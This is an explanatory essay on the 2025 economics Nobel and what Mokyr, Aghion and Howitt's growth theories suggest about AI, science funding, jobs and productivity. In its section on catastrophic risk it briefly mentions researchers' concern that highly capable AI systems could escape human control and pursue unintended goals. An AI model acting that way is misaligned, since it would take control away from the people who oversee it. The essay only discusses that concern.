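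In the lecture, Mokyr credits competition between countries with much of Europe's progress and with the burst of American science that followed the Soviet launch of Sputnik. But competition can also lead to war, as it did in August 1914. He calls this a knife-edge problem, and closes by telling Gordon that human stupidity is a more serious obstacle to growth than debt or ageing, and the most serious of all.

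### Cuts to American science

Events in the United States since January 2025 test the condition about government. Kozlov and colleagues at *Nature*, quoted by Naudé, counted more than 7,800 research grants that the Trump administration had terminated or frozen by the end of its first year. By then, about 25,000 scientists and other staff had left the agencies that oversee research. The administration also proposed cutting research budgets by 35 per cent, or $32 billion.

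That last figure was only a proposal, and Congress, which sets agencies' budgets, resisted it. In *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*, Widder (2026) reviews twenty years of budgets at the foundation, which funds much of the country's basic research outside medicine. He finds that its standing with the White House collapsed, but that the congressional spending committees never stopped defending it. President Trump signed the 2026 spending act that covers the foundation and NASA on 23 January 2026 (House Appropriations Committee, *Advancing American Strength*, 2026). Medical research has a separate budget.

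An approved budget does not bring back a cancelled grant or a scientist who has left. The dispute has since moved from how much money science gets to who controls it. The administration planned to give political appointees control over science grants. Kovac's *House passes stopgap bill that pauses changes to federal science grant-making process* reports that in September 2026 the House of Representatives passed a temporary spending bill that paused the plan. The temporary funding runs out on 11 December 2026. According to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, Congress has settled neither the 2027 budgets nor the rules protecting them. The foundation, an advocacy group, fears that the administration will delay or redirect the money.

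In Mokyr's terms, the American government became both more absent and more controlling, because it withdrew support from research and tried to direct what remained. Congress acted as a rival authority, which the Chinese court never had, so the condition has weakened but not failed. Grawert (2026), in *The Cost of the Trump Administration’s Attacks on Research Funding*, argues that the disruption could set back technology, health care and the economy by decades. Nobody can check that yet, because research often takes many years to affect output. If American innovation is still far ahead after a long period of these policies, that would count against Mokyr's theory. If the scientists continue their work abroad, the United States will lose more than the world does.

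### Sustained growth and sustainable growth

The committee also cautions that sustained growth is not the same as sustainable growth, since innovations can have harmful side effects. Mokyr argues that technology tends to correct itself, because the harm prompts people to look for a solution. For example, chemical firms developed substitutes for the refrigerants that were destroying the ozone layer, but only as governments agreed to phase the old ones out. The committee likewise says that self-correction often requires well-designed policy, for instance on climate change and antibiotic resistance, and that the delays and losses along the way can be substantial.

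Aghion's work suggests why the correction may not come by itself. In the Stockholm School of Economics' *Nobel insights on growth* (2025), committee member Anna Dreber Almenberg explains that new ideas build on older ones, so an economy whose technology developed around fossil fuels can get stuck using them. Aghion and others therefore recommend carbon taxes and research subsidies to steer inventors towards clean energy.

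In the published lecture, Mokyr calls growth "inevitable if humankind is to cope" with climate change and ageing populations. He seems to mean that growth is necessary, which does not guarantee that it will happen. He also says that institutions may fail to respond in time.

Naudé, an economist at RWTH Aachen University, rejects much of this. He thinks the laureates assume that growth is desirable and neglect energy. In his view, the Industrial Revolution was mainly a fossil-fuel revolution, and coal gave people the free time to pursue science. In their county study, Mokyr and his co-authors found that closeness to coal did little to explain where early textile mills were located. But the study covers only early industrialisation, so it leaves open whether growth could have lasted without coal and oil. World energy use rose ninefold between 1900 and 2000, and fossil fuels supplied most of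 it.

Naudé mainly disputes the assumption that clean inputs can easily replace dirty ones and that services can replace materials. If they can, a carbon tax shifts production and growth continues. Naudé argues that the world's use of raw materials has kept rising along with GDP. This is a fair challenge to the claim that the problem is solving itself, but the trend comes from decades when most countries taxed carbon lightly or not at all, so it is not evidence of what strong policies would achieve.

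He also argues that endless growth is physically impossible. If energy use grew by 2.3 per cent a year for 400 years, it would increase about 9,000 times, and the waste heat alone would boil the Earth's surface. This limits energy use, but it limits income only if income cannot grow without more energy. Some of his other figures are wrong. He writes that growth of about 2 per cent a year would take world GDP to $500 trillion by 2037, but at that rate it would be only about a quarter larger than in 2026.

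The complaint about desirability is partly unfair to the committee, which lists new medicines, safer cars and better food among the benefits of growth. It is a stronger objection to the theory. In Aghion and Howitt's basic model, growth can be too fast, but only because firms waste research on taking each other's customers. The model leaves out environmental damage, so it cannot show whether further growth in a rich country is worth that damage.

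## What has the award been taken to say about artificial intelligence?

The prize committee's only claim about artificial intelligence (AI) was that it "could reinforce the feedback between propositional and prescriptive knowledge" and so help useful knowledge accumulate faster. The committee did not estimate how large this effect would be. The claim appears in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' plain-language paper, whose growth chart marks AI alongside the steam engine and the three-phase generator.

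It attributed the idea to Mokyr's work, but *A Culture of Growth* came out in 2016, years before chatbots such as ChatGPT. The claim applies his theory to a new case, and he did not find it in the historical record.

### How AI could strengthen the feedback loop

AI can contribute to growth most directly by making existing knowledge easier to find. In the eighteenth century, the potter Josiah Wedgwood wrote to the chemist Antoine Lavoisier about glazes and kilns. *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, cpwalker's 2026 essay applying Mokyr's theory to AI, argues that AI can now play the part of such a correspondent. For example, an engineer may know what a battery cathode must do but not know the research on materials that could improve it. Mitra Chem, a battery company, has built the relevant physics and chemistry into its machine-learning models and reports that it now gets from laboratory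 to production in a tenth of the time.

Easier access also helps people combine ideas. A hundred ideas can form 4,950 pairs and two hundred can form 19,900, so doubling the number of ideas an inventor can find roughly quadruples the number of possible pairs. Most will be useless, and somebody still has to identify the useful ones.

AI can also serve as a scientific instrument, as the improved microscope did in the nineteenth century. This is the use Mokyr stresses most.

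A simple example shows how strengthening the loop would affect progress. Suppose a scientific advance worth 1 leads to better tools, which lead to a further advance worth 0.5. If each later advance is also worth half the one before, the total never exceeds 2. If each is worth 0.9 of the one before, the total approaches 10. If each is worth at least as much as the last, the total grows without limit. AI could raise this ratio or shorten the time each round takes. Mokyr said in Aventine's *Newsletter / Issue No. 49* (2025) that a loop of this kind may never settle down and may keep expanding.

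### Mokyr's statements since the award

Mokyr was hopeful about AI from the start, though his claims for it have varied. In Marketplace's *Nobel laureate Joel Mokyr on innovation, AI, and humans messing things up* (2025), a radio interview in the week of the award, he called AI "another tool for us to do research" and said that none of the pessimistic predictions about it would come true. He was much less confident about politics, saying that if technology improves and institutions do not, people who are likely to misuse power will get more of it.

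Mokyr was more cautious when he spoke to Aventine three weeks after the announcement. He said that predicting the effects of AI now would be like asking Thomas Newcomen in the early days of steam how his engine would change the world. He thought people underrated AI's ability to fit a lesson or a treatment to the individual, since teachers and doctors mostly have to treat everyone alike. But he did not expect AI to create abundance. Climate change, public debt and ageing populations were all making things worse, and he would be "quite happy" if AI merely kept living standards where they are.

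This forecast is modest for someone who thinks the feedback loop can expand without limit. The two views are compatible if the problems grow as fast as the technology, but he gave no figures for either.

In his Nobel lecture in December 2025, Mokyr asked whether AI was the "mother" of all general-purpose technologies, meaning technologies that people use and improve across many industries. He did not answer directly, but said on a slide that it was "clearly a fabulous RA", or research assistant. The slide also included a longer passage calling AI the best research assistant ever devised, and noted that ChatGPT had written it in under 20 seconds. Some of that wording reappears in CEIBS's account of his Shanghai speech in March 2026, which presents ChatGPT's ability to synthesise complex data and give "real-time recommendations" as established fact. This part of the account is therefore weak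 evidence of what Mokyr himself thinks AI can do.

The lecture's most specific example was GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that predicts which crystal structures would be stable. Mokyr credited it with identifying 2.2 million new ones, but these are predictions, and DeepMind classed only about 380,000 of them as the most stable. In 2024 the materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined some of the proposed compounds and found little evidence that any were at once new, credible and useful. GNoME shows that AI can produce candidates extremely quickly, but this is a smaller achievement than adding 2.2 million items to useful knowledge.

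Mokyr made his strongest claim on Freakonomics Radio in March 2026, when he said that AI's potential to speed up science made it one of the greatest revolutions since the computer, and maybe since the printing press. He also explained why its use in teaching could matter so much for growth. The economist William Baumol had pointed out that some work hardly becomes more productive, because the labour is the product. A string quartet, for example, takes as long to play as it ever did. Teaching has also hardly become more productive, and services like it take up a growing share of a country's spending as other industries become more efficient. If AI can raise productivity in these services, it removes something that has long slowed growth.

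By July Mokyr seemed to think that AI was getting too much attention. Российская газета's *Нобелевский лауреат Мокир* (2026), an article in a Russian government newspaper, reports him as saying that AI was taking all the oxygen in the room. He expected technologies for reversing ageing to overtake it. The text of his lecture, published the same month, also gives AI a fairly small part. Its conclusion, which Conversable Economist's *Is Progress Sustainable?* (2026) quotes, lists machine learning and robotics among several technologies that could help people cope with climate change and ageing. The blog itself suggests that AI may matter less in the workplace than as a source of ideas nobody had considered.

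### The November 2026 interview

Mokyr gave his most recent long interview in November 2026 to *Capitalisn't*, Chicago Booth Review's podcast about capitalism. The hosts, Luigi Zingales and Bethany McLean, suggested that events had confirmed his old optimism about technology. Mokyr repeated that there is no evidence people will ever run out of ideas.

McLean then asked whether the prediction changes if AI mainly regurgitates what people already know. Mokyr replied that much innovation recombines existing ideas, and people can only recombine ideas they know about, so easier access to knowledge makes innovation easier. This is a good answer because it doesn't depend on AI having ideas of its own. He could also have disputed the premise. In February 2026, as cpwalker recounts, the computer scientist Donald Knuth published a solution by Anthropic's Claude to a problem Knuth had worked on for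 years, and AI has gone much further in mathematics since.

He was less cheerful about investment. The sums going into AI and its power supply worried him "a great deal", and he called the boom "something of a speculative bubble", though he added that bubbles are not abnormal. This doesn't conflict with his optimism, since investors can pay too much for a technology that turns out to be very useful.

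According to Chicago Booth Review's summary, Mokyr is less worried about AI than about institutions, including society's tolerance of heretics, the ability of newcomers to challenge dominant firms, and the public institutions that settle what counts as established fact. He still wants faster progress, the summary adds, because climate change and ageing are urgent. He had expressed a similar view a year earlier, when Wang (2025), in *Nobel Laureate Mokyr on AI, Innovation and the Uneasy Marriage of Tech*, reported after his visit to Beijing that he would like China to go as fast and as far as it can.

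These positions are in some tension, because if institutions fail when technology changes too quickly for them, speeding up technology makes failure more likely. Mokyr's answer seems to be that delay is worse. That may be right for clean energy or medicine, where the harm from waiting is fairly clear. It is harder to see why it should hold for every use of AI, including those that do nothing for the climate or ageing populations.

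### Catastrophic risk

The committee did not mention catastrophic risks from AI in its plain-language paper. Mokyr has mentioned them, mostly because interviewers asked. He told Marketplace that he does not share the "apocalyptic view" that AI will replace the human race, but did not explain why. On Freakonomics Radio he accepted that people could misuse AI and probably already do, and compared AI with the first hammers and axes, which early humans also used on one another. Asked whether AI, social media or climate change was today's equivalent of the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, he answered, "No, nuclear weapons."

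Mokyr's lists of the gravest dangers change from one interview to the next, but none includes AI. In his Nobel lecture, he even counted "technophobic hysteria peddlers" among the sources of harmful misinformation, along with anti-vaccine campaigners, though he did not say whether he had warnings about AI in mind.

All of this concerns misuse, but many AI researchers worry that people could lose control of highly capable systems that pursue goals nobody intended. The comparison with axes does not address this risk, because an axe does nothing until somebody picks it up. Mokyr's opinion on the question may be correct, but his prize-winning work is about people adopting or resisting tools, and it offers little evidence either way about systems that act on their own.

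### Competition and jobs

Aghion, who shared half of the prize with Howitt, has argued that AI could make new ideas easier to find, which would reverse the trend that Bloom and co-authors measured. But he has also argued that dominant firms could block the newcomers who would use those ideas.

The simple version of their model shows how both effects work. With a yearly profit of 10, an interest rate of 5 per cent and a research cost of 40 per innovation, rivals replaced a fifth of the leading products each year, and growth was 2.0 per cent. Suppose AI cuts the research cost to 32. Firms then do more research until the value of an innovation has also fallen to 32, which happens at a replacement rate of about 26 per cent (10 ÷ (0.05 + 0.2625) = 32). Since each improvement adds 10 per cent, growth rises to 2.6 per cent. But if the leading firms can keep the replacement rate at 20 per cent, growth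 stays at 2.0 per cent, and cheaper research only makes successful innovators richer. Even if leading firms did not obstruct their rivals, the real gain would be somewhat smaller than 0.6 points, because faster growth raises interest rates.

Howitt told reporters on the day of the award that AI had amazing possibilities but could also replace highly skilled workers. He said private incentives alone would not settle this conflict in the best way for society, and he thought governments would have to regulate AI.

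Aventine asked Mokyr whether this wave of technology might destroy more jobs than it creates. He said that this time is basically no different, and that the real danger is a shortage of workers. He pointed out that populations are ageing, people work fewer hours over their lives than a century ago, and most of the women who could join the workforce already have. He added that new kinds of work keep appearing, and that his grandmother in 1910 could not have imagined a video game designer. He conceded to Marketplace that some people always lose, and recommended more flexible training so that they can switch to other tasks.

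The argument about ageing is sound but limited, because a general shortage of workers does little to help a translator whose skill has lost its value. The argument about new jobs depends on people being better than machines at the new tasks. People were better at them when the machines were looms and engines, each of which did a narrow range of things. If AI can learn a new task as soon as it appears, the precedent is much weaker.

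### Is AI speeding up research?

The hopeful reading of the award depends on AI speeding up progress in science and technology, not just increasing the amount of work scientists do. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 British and American scientists for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, which would let them do about a fifth more work in a 40-hour week. This is a large gain from a new tool, but Bloom and co-authors found that research effort has to keep doubling to hold growth steady, and a fifth more effort is only about a quarter of one doubling.

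The survey also found that 41 per cent of the scientists had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, while about 25 per cent had a shrinking one. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages such as testing and checking. A growing backlog isn't necessarily bad, since it may mean that scientists have more good ideas to choose from, but an untested hypothesis is not yet useful knowledge. In Mokyr's terms, AI has so far added more to the supply of ideas than to the laboratory skill needed to test them, much as Leonardo had plenty of designs but lacked the workmanship to build them.

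AI may also narrow research as it speeds it up. A study by Hao, Xu, Li and Evans, which cpwalker describes, found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers and receive nearly five times as many citations. But the range of topics studied shrank by 4.6 per cent, and follow-on engagement between scientists fell by 22 per cent. More ambitious scientists may have taken up AI sooner, which would explain part of the difference in output, but the narrowing is harder to explain that way. AI works best where data are plentiful, and cpwalker worries that this draws scientists away from questions that could open up new fields.

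The essay also argues, in a point central to Mokyr's theory, that automated tools can give engineers a recipe that works without teaching them why it works. When Watt's engine lost steam, he could check its construction, fuel and seals before deciding that he needed a theorist's help. An engineer whose AI-designed cathode fails may not be able to tell a real scientific surprise from a faulty sensor or an error in the model. If nobody recognises the surprise, scientists can't learn from it, and half of the feedback loop between science and practice is missing.

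Failed predictions can be valuable. In 2020, engineers at a Toyota laboratory in North America found that solid battery materials were cracking in a way existing theory had not predicted. Researchers at Vanderbilt University used the finding to revise the theory, and the revised theory gave the engineers new design rules. The essay proposes a reporting system for failed predictions, like the one doctors use for unexpected drug reactions.

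The worry is reasonable, but the essay doesn't show how often engineers miss such surprises. AI can also explain a result to anyone who asks, and researchers can use it to search for anomalies. The outcome depends partly on whether companies share their failures, and they have commercial reasons not to.

### A second Industrial Revolution?

So far the acceleration is hard to see in the economy. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in businesses outside farming was 2.1 per cent higher than a year earlier. That is a healthy rate, but it is at the low end of the range for the previous two years.

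Mokyr objects to such figures. He told Aventine that statisticians designed GDP for an economy that produced wheat and steel, and that it misses most of the value of things like WhatsApp and satellite navigation, which cost users little or nothing. GDP could therefore miss some of AI's benefits to consumers, but it would still reflect a large fall in what it costs businesses to produce what they sell. A better reason for patience is that British living standards hardly rose in the first eighty years of the Industrial Revolution, the period Mokyr studies.

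The economist Carl Benedikt Frey is more doubtful. In his view, new technology, including AI, does not necessarily raise productivity (Partridge, 2026). In another episode of the Chicago Booth Review podcast, he argued that progress can reverse when entrenched institutions block new ideas. This is close to Mokyr's position, although Frey was discussing growth, not the prize.

People who compare AI with the Industrial Revolution can have very different growth rates in mind. On the higher estimate, English growth was 0.2 per cent a year before 1700, and it has averaged about 1.5 per cent over the past two centuries. That is a rise of 1.3 percentage points, or more than sevenfold. Another rise of 1.3 points would bring growth to 2.8 per cent, the figure Clancy gave in July 2026 for growth after a comparable acceleration, and incomes would double every 25 years. If growth instead multiplied by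 the same factor again, it would reach about 11 per cent, and incomes would double in less than seven years.

The case for something like the second figure is that AI could replace researchers as well as help them. Population has always limited the number of researchers, but companies can run more copies of an AI system whenever they can afford the computers. Faster growth would pay for more computers, which would do more research. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, about ten times the normal speed. He was not writing about the award, and biology advancing ten times as fast would not by itself make income grow ten times as fast, because clinical trials and building factories would still take time.

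Mokyr has given conflicting signals about how far history can settle this. The day before his Nobel lecture, he spoke at IVA, the Swedish academy of engineering sciences. IVA's *Lessons of history are almost completely useless!* (2025) quotes him as saying that life today is so different from the past that history's lessons are of almost no use. He was talking about modern life in general and did not mention AI. In the lecture, he argued that innovation would continue "if the patterns of the past hold up". He may have meant that people can learn from history what helps them innovate, but not what they will invent or how fast incomes will grow as a result. His comparison of AI with Newcomen's engine fits that reading. So does his remark on Freakonomics Radio, borrowed from the philosopher Karl Popper, that anyone who could predict the course of invention would be the inventor.
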